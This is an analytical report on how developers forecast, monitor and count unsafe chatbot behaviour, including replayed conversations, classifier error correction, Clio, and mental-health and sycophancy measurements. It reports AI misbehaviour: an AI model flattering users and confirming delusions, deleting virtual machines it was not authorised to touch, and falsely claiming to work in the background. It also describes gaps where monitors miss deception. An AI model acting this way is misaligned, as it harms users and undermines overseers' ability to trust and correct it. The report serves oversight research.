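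- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could safely run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- access to network services that let it read information but not change anything

To test the realism, the researchers showed another program based on GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows realism only as judged by one model, and a person or a different model might notice faults that GPT-5.4 misses in its own work. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were also similar to the real ones. This is better evidence because those rates are what they wanted to forecast.

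The original conversation becomes less useful when the new model takes a different approach. A more capable agent may run commands that don't appear in it, so the simulator has to invent more of the results.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's main study because they do not have its users' conversations. The researchers therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply for each of 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

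Outsiders also can't usually read a commercial model's full reasoning, which the graders used to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* The WildChat rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real ones, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. This is enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to show whether a failure has doubled. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools. WildChat contains little such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages,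 and in 3% the user only said hello.

Anyone can use a public collection of conversations to compare companies, which is an advantage over private data. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to search for serious misalignment. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

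It is unclear what this agreement means, and Sheahan and Carroll leave the question open. Everyday conversations may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as making things up, in which case neither ranking would be good evidence of serious misalignment. They also warn that an OpenAI grader might favour other OpenAI models. A second grader, OpenAI's o3, produced almost the same order, but it could share the bias.

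WildChat's conversations were with ChatGPT, and the researchers could check the forecasts only against OpenAI's private data, so the ranking also doesn't show that WildChat predicts how often other companies' models fail in use. To find out, Anthropic or Google would have to run the same comparison on their own users' conversations.

### What a matching rate proves

OpenAI uses the same graders to produce the forecast and the result it checks the forecast against. This is sensible for testing the replay, because using different graders would add another source of disagreement. But a grading mistake can affect both, so the forecast can match the result even when both are wrong.

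Suppose a model encourages dependence in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches all of these but also flags 30 harmless ones. The measured rate is 40 per 100,000. If the next model encourages dependence in 20 replies and the grader still flags 30 harmless ones, the measured rate rises to 50. A simulation that forecasts 50 would match the measured rate exactly, but both would show a 25% increase when the real failures had doubled. OpenAI used graders it had already validated for its system cards, and it cautions that they may be imperfect. A stronger check would be to have people label a random sample of the real conversations, including some that the grader had passed.

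Another weakness of the graders for dishonesty is that they read the model's reasoning. If a newer model writes less about what it intends, the graders may flag fewer replies even though the model deceives people just as often. This is a concern with GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

Even an accurate rate would describe only the model's behaviour, not its effect on users. The observed rate for emotional reliance means the grader flagged about 32 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. Those 32 replies could have gone to 32 people who each saw one and forgot it, or to one lonely person who saw all of them.

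### Use in later releases

OpenAI published experimental forecasts for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 before the study appeared and has continued to use the method. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much forbidden content as GPT-5.5. The only statistically significant changes were a predicted rise in forbidden sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and a predicted fall in bad responses about mental health from 0.03% to 0.02%. The company used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing several categories. If ten categories were tested at that threshold and none had really changed, one would, on average, appear significant by chance.

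OpenAI made these predictions by comparing two simulations, one for each model, so that flaws shared by both would tend to cancel out. It also compared a simulation of GPT-5.5 with that model's real use and found a median error of a factor of 1.2. This suggests that the replay has improved, but it doesn't test a forecast, because the simulation and the real use involved the same model and the same conversations.

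OpenAI never properly checked its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed its simulation too much to compare the old forecasts fairly with the new measurements. It promised to make such comparisons possible in future. Improving the method was reasonable, but it meant the company missed a second test on a new release. A developer can avoid this by keeping a working copy of the old graders and software until it has checked the forecasts made with them.

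The simulation of coding work predicted that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of use by OpenAI's employees gives this prediction some support, as it found an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and shut down work that was running on them. OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about internal use, because its staff rely heavily on the settings that make the model most persistent.

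The method has not replaced Challenging Prompts. In June 2026, OpenAI described them as its current basis for system cards and launch decisions, and in September it reported them again for GPT-6 Astra, alongside the replay of internal coding tasks. Both are worth keeping, because hard prompts show how a model handles a suicidal user or a would-be attacker, who might appear only a few times in a random sample. A replay better estimates how often ordinary users will encounter a failure, provided that the developer counts failures after release.

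## Counting unsafe behaviour in deployed systems

After release, a developer can estimate how often a model misbehaves by sampling conversations, flagging suspicious ones with a classifier, and having people check some of the flags.

The measured rate of unsafe behaviour depends on which conversations are sampled. A random sample represents all the traffic it came from, while a sample of conversations that users complained about will contain far more failures. The rate also depends on whether the developer counts replies, conversations or users. If one reply in a 200-reply conversation is unsafe, the failure rate is 0.5% per reply, but the whole conversation counts as a failure and the user counts as affected.

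The classifier is often a language model with written instructions. It can flag users at risk, such as those who seem suicidal, or replies that break the developer's rules. Only the count of rule-breaking replies measures how often the model behaves unsafely, because a model may respond well to a user in crisis.

People then read some of the flagged conversations and, ideally, some that the classifier passed, to estimate how often it wrongly flags a conversation and how often it misses a failure. The developer needs both error rates to estimate the number of real failures from the number of flags.

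### Why most flags can be false

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of unsafe conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it doesn't flag. Suppose a developer uses a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity to check a million conversations, of which 0.1% are unsafe.

| | Unsafe | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 |
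| Not flagged | 100 | 994,005 | 994,105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier labels 99.5% of the conversations correctly, but 85% of its flags are false. A developer who reported the share of flagged conversations, 0.59%, would overstate the true rate almost sixfold.

The problem gets worse as the behaviour gets rarer. OpenAI compares its mental-health monitoring to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If one conversation in 10,000 were unsafe, fewer than 2% of the flags in the example would be correct. OpenAI accepts some false flags because a stricter classifier would miss too many of the conversations OpenAI wants to find.

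A developer who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them. The flags consist of the unsafe conversations that the classifier caught and the harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

share flagged = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

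true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000895 / 0.895 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

A small error in the specificity figure can make the corrected rate badly wrong. Suppose the developer believes the specificity is 99.5% when it is really 99.4%. The classifier would then flag 6,894 conversations, and the formula would give 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If the specificity were really 99.6%, the formula would give a rate slightly below zero, which is impossible. Errors in the sensitivity figure matter less. If sensitivity were really 80% instead of 90%, the formula would give 0.089%.

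To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, reviewers would have to label about 19,000 harmless conversations. Even an error that small could double the estimated rate of unsafe behaviour or reduce it to zero.

A small check can miss a false-flag rate that would matter in deployment. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) describes the selection of 332 mental-health conversations from HealthBench, a public set of 5,000 health conversations. Compared with human review, the selection had a sensitivity of 0.980 and a specificity of 1.000. These figures would be consistent with a check of 100 conversations, about half of them on mental health, with one disagreement. By the rule of three, finding no false flags in about 50 harmless conversations only rules out a false-flag rate above roughly 6%. That may be good enough for sorting a benchmark, but a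 monitor with a false-flag rate of even 1% would produce nearly 10,000 false flags in the example.

Reviewing a random sample of the flagged conversations makes it unnecessary to know the specificity. If people read 600 of the 5,895 flagged conversations and find that 92 are unsafe, then about 15% of the flags, or about 900, are correct. Dividing 900 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of about 1,000 unsafe conversations in total.

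The developer still has to estimate the classifier's sensitivity, but the 100 unsafe conversations it missed are scattered among the 994,105 it passed. Reviewers who read 10,000 of these at random would expect to find about one. The developer could instead run the classifier on conversations already known to be unsafe, but these tend to be the obvious ones, so the estimate would probably be too high.

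Uncorrected counts understate decreases in unsafe behaviour as well as increases. If the true rate in the example halved, the number of flags would fall by only 8%.

### Monitoring with less reading

Reading users' conversations is slow and intrusive, so Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns in them automatically (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, such as the task the user asked for. A second program converts each description into a list of numbers, giving similar descriptions similar numbers, and groups the descriptions whose numbers are close. A language model then gives each group a title and summary and arranges the groups into broader categories. Analysts can browse these categories and see, for example, which have unusually many refusals.

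Clio has four protections for privacy. The model must leave private details out of its descriptions and again out of its summaries. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a final check removes any group whose summary still contains private information. In an audit that began with 5,000 conversations, no group in the final output contained private data. That result doesn't rule out leaks from a deliberate attack, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from Clio's output.

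To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, though real ones are probably messier. Clio is also cheap to run, at about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate abuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it can trace the results to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff may then read conversations flagged for breaking the company's rules. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam and removed them. Staff who read conversations one at a time would probably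 have missed the pattern.

Clio can also show where another classifier goes wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the researchers found that the classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with a CV and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

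These comparisons can't supply the sensitivity and specificity for a Rogan–Gladen correction, because they treat another language model's rating as the truth. They do show that a classifier's error rates depend on the topic, which is a problem for the correction. If more job seekers use the chatbot during a recession, false flags will rise even though the model and the classifier have not changed. A developer therefore has to measure the error rates again when use changes.

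Clio looks for patterns shared by many conversations, so it is not very useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Tamkin and colleagues also point out that it cannot prove a behaviour is absent.

### OpenAI's mental-health figures

In October 2025, OpenAI published several measurements of how ChatGPT handles psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. The table lists them and adds one calculated row, the reduction in failures on the hard tests, so that all the improvements are in the same unit.

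| Measurement | Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who show signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages that show signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Hard test: replies that comply, old and new GPT-5 | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |
| Hard test: fall in failures (calculated) | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Real use: fall in replies that do not fully comply | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
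| Clinicians: fall in undesired replies, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The top two rows describe users, so they are not failure rates, but the numbers of people are still large. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites Wired's figure of more than 800 million weekly users, 0.15% of whom would be 1.2 million people. It also cites Wired's estimate that about 2.4 million people may be expressing suicidal thoughts or putting the chatbot ahead of family, school or work. That estimate appears to add the two groups of 1.2 million, but OpenAI notes that its categories overlap, so the sum would count anyone in both groups twice.

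The percentages for users and messages differ partly because one person can send hundreds of messages in a week. For suicide, OpenAI also used different definitions. It counted users whose conversations explicitly indicated potential suicidal planning or intent, but counted messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so dividing one figure by the other wouldn't give the number of such messages per person.

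The hard tests and the figures from real use both compare the October update with the August version of GPT-5, so readers can compare the two sets of results, with some caution. For suicide and self-harm, failures fell by similar amounts, 61% on the tests and 65% in real use. For the other two categories, the improvement was clearly larger on the tests than in real use.

The choice of test cases may explain some of this, since OpenAI built both tests around cases that its earlier models handled poorly. If an exam contained only questions that one student got wrong, another student of equal ability would score higher, because the two would not make all the same mistakes. A new model may likewise score higher on such a test without being much better overall. The fall in unsafe behaviour in real use suggests that a good part of the improvement was genuine.

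Even tests of the same subject can give different results. On the same day, OpenAI published scores from two other self-harm tests. Compliance rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on one and from 80.5% to 89.0% on the other, so failure rates fell by 47% and 44%, less than the 61% in the table.

The figures for real use also reflect safeguards outside the model. OpenAI had expanded access to crisis hotlines and begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models, and it attributes the 65% fall in its suicide and self-harm figure to additional safeguards as well as the improved model. Measuring real use has the advantage of including these protections, but it can't separate their effects.

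The announcement gives neither absolute failure rates nor the classifiers' sensitivity and specificity. OpenAI later published some absolute rates, including one for emotional reliance, in its study of replayed conversations. If OpenAI did not remove false flags from its counts, the true fall may have been larger than it reported.

The clinicians' ratings are harder to compare with the rest because their baseline is an older model, GPT-4o. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies and agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and random disagreement makes an improvement look smaller.

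Suppose the share of undesired replies really falls from 40% to 10%, a reduction of 75%, and each clinician misjudges 15% of replies at random. Two clinicians would then agree about 75% of the time, which is within OpenAI's range, but they would record a fall from 43% to 22%, a reduction of only 49%. Disagreement among clinicians could therefore explain much of the difference between their ratings and the automated scores. The difference may also arise because the automated grader follows OpenAI's written definitions closely and the clinicians don't fully share them.

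All nine comparisons show an improvement, which is fairly strong evidence that ChatGPT's replies came closer to what OpenAI wanted, though how much closer is uncertain. The hard-test scores also don't show which of the three problems ChatGPT handles best, since one set of prompts may be harder than another.

### Later measurements

OpenAI warned that its estimates might change as its definitions and methods changed, and that later figures might not be comparable. Most of its later publications on mental health report test results instead of new rates from real use. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, newer models followed the company's policies in roughly 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared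 with 86% for an earlier model. The May 2026 safety update reported gains only on OpenAI's internal tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public benchmark that covers everyday problems as well as emergencies. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that it has 1,215 artificial conversations, of which 28.3% are emergencies. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote scoring criteria and a third reviewed them. Emergencies are far more common in the benchmark than in the October 2025 estimates for ChatGPT, and OpenAI cautions that the mix of topics does not match real use. The average score therefore can't show how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. The grader is also OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so an independent check would be useful.

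In an independent test in August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 artificial users in crisis and 77 versions of models from eight developers. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the artificial users were deliberately difficult cases, so these percentages do not estimate how often this happens in real use. But Transluce did make the simulations more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real mental-health conversations. The results support OpenAI's claim that newer models respond better, without relying on OpenAI's grading.

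Outsiders can also test a live monitor by giving it cases it should flag, as Common Sense Media did with ChatGPT's alerts to parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that more than a dozen new accounts produced no alerts.

OpenAI disputes that this reflects how the alerts normally work. It says that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, and that most of the testing may have finished before then, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alerts. Even if OpenAI is right, a teenager could be in danger during those hours. The test is too small to estimate the monitor's sensitivity for accounts in general, especially as older accounts did produce alerts. OpenAI could help settle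 the dispute by publishing how often and how quickly its alerts fire on planted cases.

### What monitoring misses

Published figures often leave out business customers and software that other companies build on a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Tamkin and colleagues excluded all business and API traffic from their published results, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers only individual plans. If a company used the API to build a companion app for lonely people, none of its users' conversations would count towards these figures. Anthropic does run Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but not on conversations from certain trusted organisations whose agreements prevent it from keeping their data.

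OpenAI's replay study also excluded users who had opted out of sharing their data. If people with something to hide are more likely to opt out, the study would underestimate risky use. Cautious professionals may also be more likely to opt out, which would raise the estimate. The developer can't use the remaining conversations to tell which effect is larger.

Developers cannot see most use of open-weight models, which anyone can download. When people run such a model on their own computers, the developer receives no record of the conversations. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. A developer that offers the same model through its own website can monitor use there, but the rate of unsafe behaviour it finds may be a poor guide to the rate in downloaded copies, particularly since someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid the monitored version.

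Even a developer with complete logs would miss part of some attempts at misuse. Tamkin and colleagues point out that a user can split a harmful project into requests to several developers' models. Each developer might then see only a harmless part.

Logs also don't show what users do after a conversation ends. Suppose two people ask ChatGPT about overdoses and receive the same good reply. One then calls a friend, and the other takes an overdose. The two records could be identical, and a monitor would count both as successes. Clio has the same limit because it analyses only conversations.

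### What developers disclose

OpenAI has published unusually specific figures on mental health, but it chose what to measure and when to release the results. In its first report on teenagers' use, in October 2026, it gave an average of under 15 minutes a day. It also reported that in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. The Indian Express describes this as an attempt to show that the company's measures are working. Nobody can tell how many of these users would have stopped anyway without data on similar conversations that had no reminder.

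Anthropic's paper on Clio describes the method and its weaknesses in more detail than OpenAI's announcement does, but it mostly reports what people use Claude for and gives no overall rate of unsafe replies. Anthropic has since estimated how often conversations show signs of disempowerment, in which a person may come to rely on the model's judgement over their own.

Less public data is available for developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Transluce tested models from both companies and from Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, but its dataset on real mental-health use covers only ChatGPT and Claude. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) blames much of the lack of knowledge on "intentional opacity" by large technology companies. Google says Gemini has more than 750 million active users, so even a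 very low rate of bad replies could affect many people.

Companies have some legitimate reasons for caution. Tamkin and colleagues mention users' privacy and the risk of revealing information about customers to competitors. A company that publishes a failure rate may also look worse than a competitor that doesn't. But neither privacy nor competition obviously prevents a company from publishing a total count along with the classifier's error rates.

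Official guidance is still at an early stage. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report on work by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six kinds:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
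- operations, or whether the service runs consistently
- human factors, such as whether the system is clear to its users and gives good answers
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with laws and standards
- large-scale impacts on people

Counting unsafe replies could come under several of these headings, which may be one reason companies' figures are hard to compare. The workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and that it was often unclear what to measure. Rao and colleagues also describe how little a developer may know about a product that another company builds on its model. The company that runs the product has the logs but may be unable to share them lawfully if they contain personal data.

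The NIST report documents these problems but sets no rules for solving them. It doesn't require developers to publish a behaviour rate, and it doesn't specify how large a sample they should check. One participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. OpenAI, for example, gave no margins of error for its October 2025 figures.

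## What user feedback and user studies show

Users know things that aren't in a conversation log, such as whether they followed the advice and how they felt the next day. Developers and researchers learn some of this from ratings, surveys, written complaints and changes in users' tone.

### Who gives feedback

The table shows who supplies each signal and what it is likely to miss.

| Signal | Who supplies it | What it is likely to miss |
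|---|---|---|
| Ratings, such as a thumbs up | Users who choose to click | Harmful replies that please the user |
| Written complaints | Users who notice a problem and take the trouble to describe it | Problems that users do not notice |
| Changes of tone in a conversation | All users whose conversations the developer may analyse | Failures that leave the user calm or happy |
| Survey answers | People who agree to take part | Effects that people forget, misjudge or prefer to hide |

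Anthropic lets Claude users rate a conversation with a thumbs up or down, which also sends the company the full text. It warns that users who give ratings may not be typical, and that they are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very helpful or very bad. Ratings also don't include a reason, so someone may give a thumbs up because a reply was correct or because it agreed with them.

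Written comments give reasons, but people disagree about the same behaviour. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what users wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some complained that ChatGPT failed to push back when they behaved badly. Others lost confidence in their own work when they realised the praise had been flattery. But some valued the sycophancy as emotional support, or because it made them feel safe exploring ideas. A count of complaints would leave out these satisfied users, along with anyone who still believed the flattery.

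Surveys can reach people who would never complain, but the results depend on how the questions are asked. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. The first survey asked for one main purpose, such as companionship or entertainment. Many people had several, so the second survey asked them to rate each purpose separately. Someone who used the service for both entertainment and companionship could have been counted only as an entertainment user in the first survey.

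The researchers found that sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, which they link to less contact with other people. They did not assign anyone to use a companion, so people who were already unhappy and isolated may have been more likely to keep using one.

People also find it hard to judge what caused a problem. In a survey for the British price-comparison company Uswitch, 23% of AI users said incorrect chatbot advice had caused them a real problem (*Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice*, 2026). The problems ranged from embarrassment to financial losses and health scares. Some respondents may have blamed the chatbot for a decision they would have made anyway, while others may have followed bad advice without finding out it was wrong. The survey therefore shows that many people believe a chatbot has harmed them, but it is weak evidence of how many people chatbots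 have harmed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user approval played a large part in its decision to release the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies with a set of reward signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable replies.

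Before release, the company ran several kinds of check:

- Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts to measure skills such as mathematics and coding as well as personality and general usefulness, generally looked good.
- In a small A/B test, which compares how users respond to different versions, the people who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who talked with the model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were not specifically looking for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.
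- The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, including emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the release process. The company had to choose between good test results and the subjective concerns of a few experts, and it released the update.

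The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

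OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had not turned that goal into a test that a model had to pass before launch. It therefore had no sycophancy score to help predict how the model would behave in use, and it relied on a measure of whether users liked the model.

Thumbs-up ratings were a particularly poor substitute because OpenAI had used them in the new reward signal as well as in its A/B tests. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, even if it wins that approval through flattery.

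A sycophancy test would have helped only if it used a suitable definition of sycophancy. For example, a model could pass SycEval by sticking to its correct answers and still encourage an angry user to send a message they would regret.

OpenAI now says its decision to release the update was wrong. Its account doesn't show how often its experts had been uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. If that happened often, blocking every release that felt slightly off would have held back many good ones. OpenAI would have done better to investigate the experts' concerns before launch, for instance by testing how the model replied to people who were angry or planning something rash. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to give hands-on testing more weight.

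User feedback helped expose the problem after release. The A/B test had been favourable, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. The change was large enough for people to notice within a weekend. Users might have taken much longer to notice a model that was only slightly too agreeable.

### Conversations that undermine a user's judgement

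The GPT-4o case raises the question of whether people often approve of replies that are bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this question using conversations with Claude. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

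A conversation log rarely contains enough information to apply this definition. Suppose a user describes an argument and asks whether their partner is manipulative, and Claude says yes. The answer may be correct, and even if it is wrong, the user may ignore it. The researchers therefore measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could plausibly lead to one of these three results.

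The study used Anthropic's Clio system to analyse 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a minor factual error counts as mild potential for reality distortion, while confirming a user's delusion counts as severe.

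The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred, such as a user who sent a message Claude had written and then regretted sending it. The table gives rates per 100,000 conversations, some converted from Anthropic's rounded figures.

| Kind of disempowerment | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion: the user comes to hold false beliefs | 76 | 48 |
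| Value judgement distortion: the user adopts the model's moral judgements in place of their own | 48 | None found |
| Action distortion: the user takes actions that conflict with their values | 17 | 18 |

The last column also covers conversations with moderate potential, so its figure for actions can be higher than the one for severe potential. In the most common kind of reality distortion, the model flattered users by validating what they already believed. For instance, some users described elaborate plots against them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". In cases of action distortion, Claude often wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives.

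Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. An average across all conversations hides this difference because so many people use Claude for coding.

The researchers point out that their rates of actual disempowerment are probably too low, since people may regret a decision without returning to tell Claude. But classifier errors could push any of the rates up or down. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe cases. The rates may also include many false positives. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds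 of the reported rate for reality distortion. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

### Why people approve of them

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This was true for all three kinds and consistent across topics.

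The ratings show that users did not generally react against the disempowering conversations, so a developer could not rely on low ratings to find them. They don't prove that people liked the disempowering part, because a rating covers the whole conversation. Someone who received a confident but unfounded judgement of their partner may also have received useful help with a letter. The ratings also can't show whether the same person would have preferred a more careful reply.

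Users rated conversations below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values or adopted a moral judgement that was not their own, partly because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify these cases. But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, and people who still hold a false belief have no reason to mark down the conversation that led them to it.

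Developers often train a preference model to predict which replies people will prefer, then use its scores to train a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, would encourage disempowerment. They created 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies. For each of these conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 possible replies, and another model judged which supported disempowerment.

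The researchers then had the preference model pick the best reply from larger and larger groups. The rate at which it picked disempowering replies did not change much as the groups grew, which suggests that it neither strongly favoured nor strongly penalised them. Training with this preference model would therefore be unlikely to create the problem, but would also do little to remove it.

This result is less worrying than the user ratings, which suggest that training directly on approval could make disempowerment more common. The result is also uncertain because the prompts were artificial and the grader sometimes judged identical advice differently if one reply added a phrase such as "but you know best".

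### When users' mood worsens

OpenAI has also used worsening user mood as a signal, which doesn't require anyone to click a button. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), language models searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood had worsened, checked whether something ChatGPT did wrong might explain the change, and grouped similar problems together. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec.

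Some of the failures would be hard to find by reading only ChatGPT's replies. In one case, a user asked for an Excel program to delete certain data without making clear whether to remove individual cells or whole rows. ChatGPT did not ask which the user meant or suggest a backup, and it wrote a program that deleted whole rows. The user ran it and reported that all their data was gone. In another case, ChatGPT promised to keep working in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

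The method also found some problems by luck. ChatGPT helped one user polish a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The system flagged the conversation because the message described the sender's distress, which suggested that the user might be upset. It could have missed a similar message that didn't mention distress.

A doubled likelihood of violations makes worsening mood useful for deciding which conversations to examine first, but not for finding most violations. Suppose users' mood worsens in 10% of 100,000 conversations, and 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. There would be 200 violations in the conversations where mood worsened and 900 in the others. A developer who examined only the conversations where mood worsened would miss 82% of the violations.

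Sheahan does not publish the underlying rates, or say whether the models had information about the change in mood when they looked for violations. Information that a user became upset might make them more likely to report violations. To check the method, Sheahan used it to compare three ChatGPT models, and it reproduced known differences between them, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial than GPT-4o. This supports using the method to find broad patterns, but it doesn't confirm the factor of two.

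OpenAI's result is compatible with Sharma and colleagues' finding that users approve of disempowering conversations, because the studies examined different failures. Users tend to be upset when their data is deleted, but they may be pleased when their suspicions about a colleague are confirmed. A fall in mood is therefore good evidence of some kinds of failure but nearly useless for detecting others.

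A good reply can also make someone unhappy, for example by telling them that their business plan will probably lose money. A developer that trained a model to keep users cheerful could repeat the mistake of the GPT-4o update. Sheahan avoids this by using mood only to select conversations for closer inspection.

### Trials that measure effects on people

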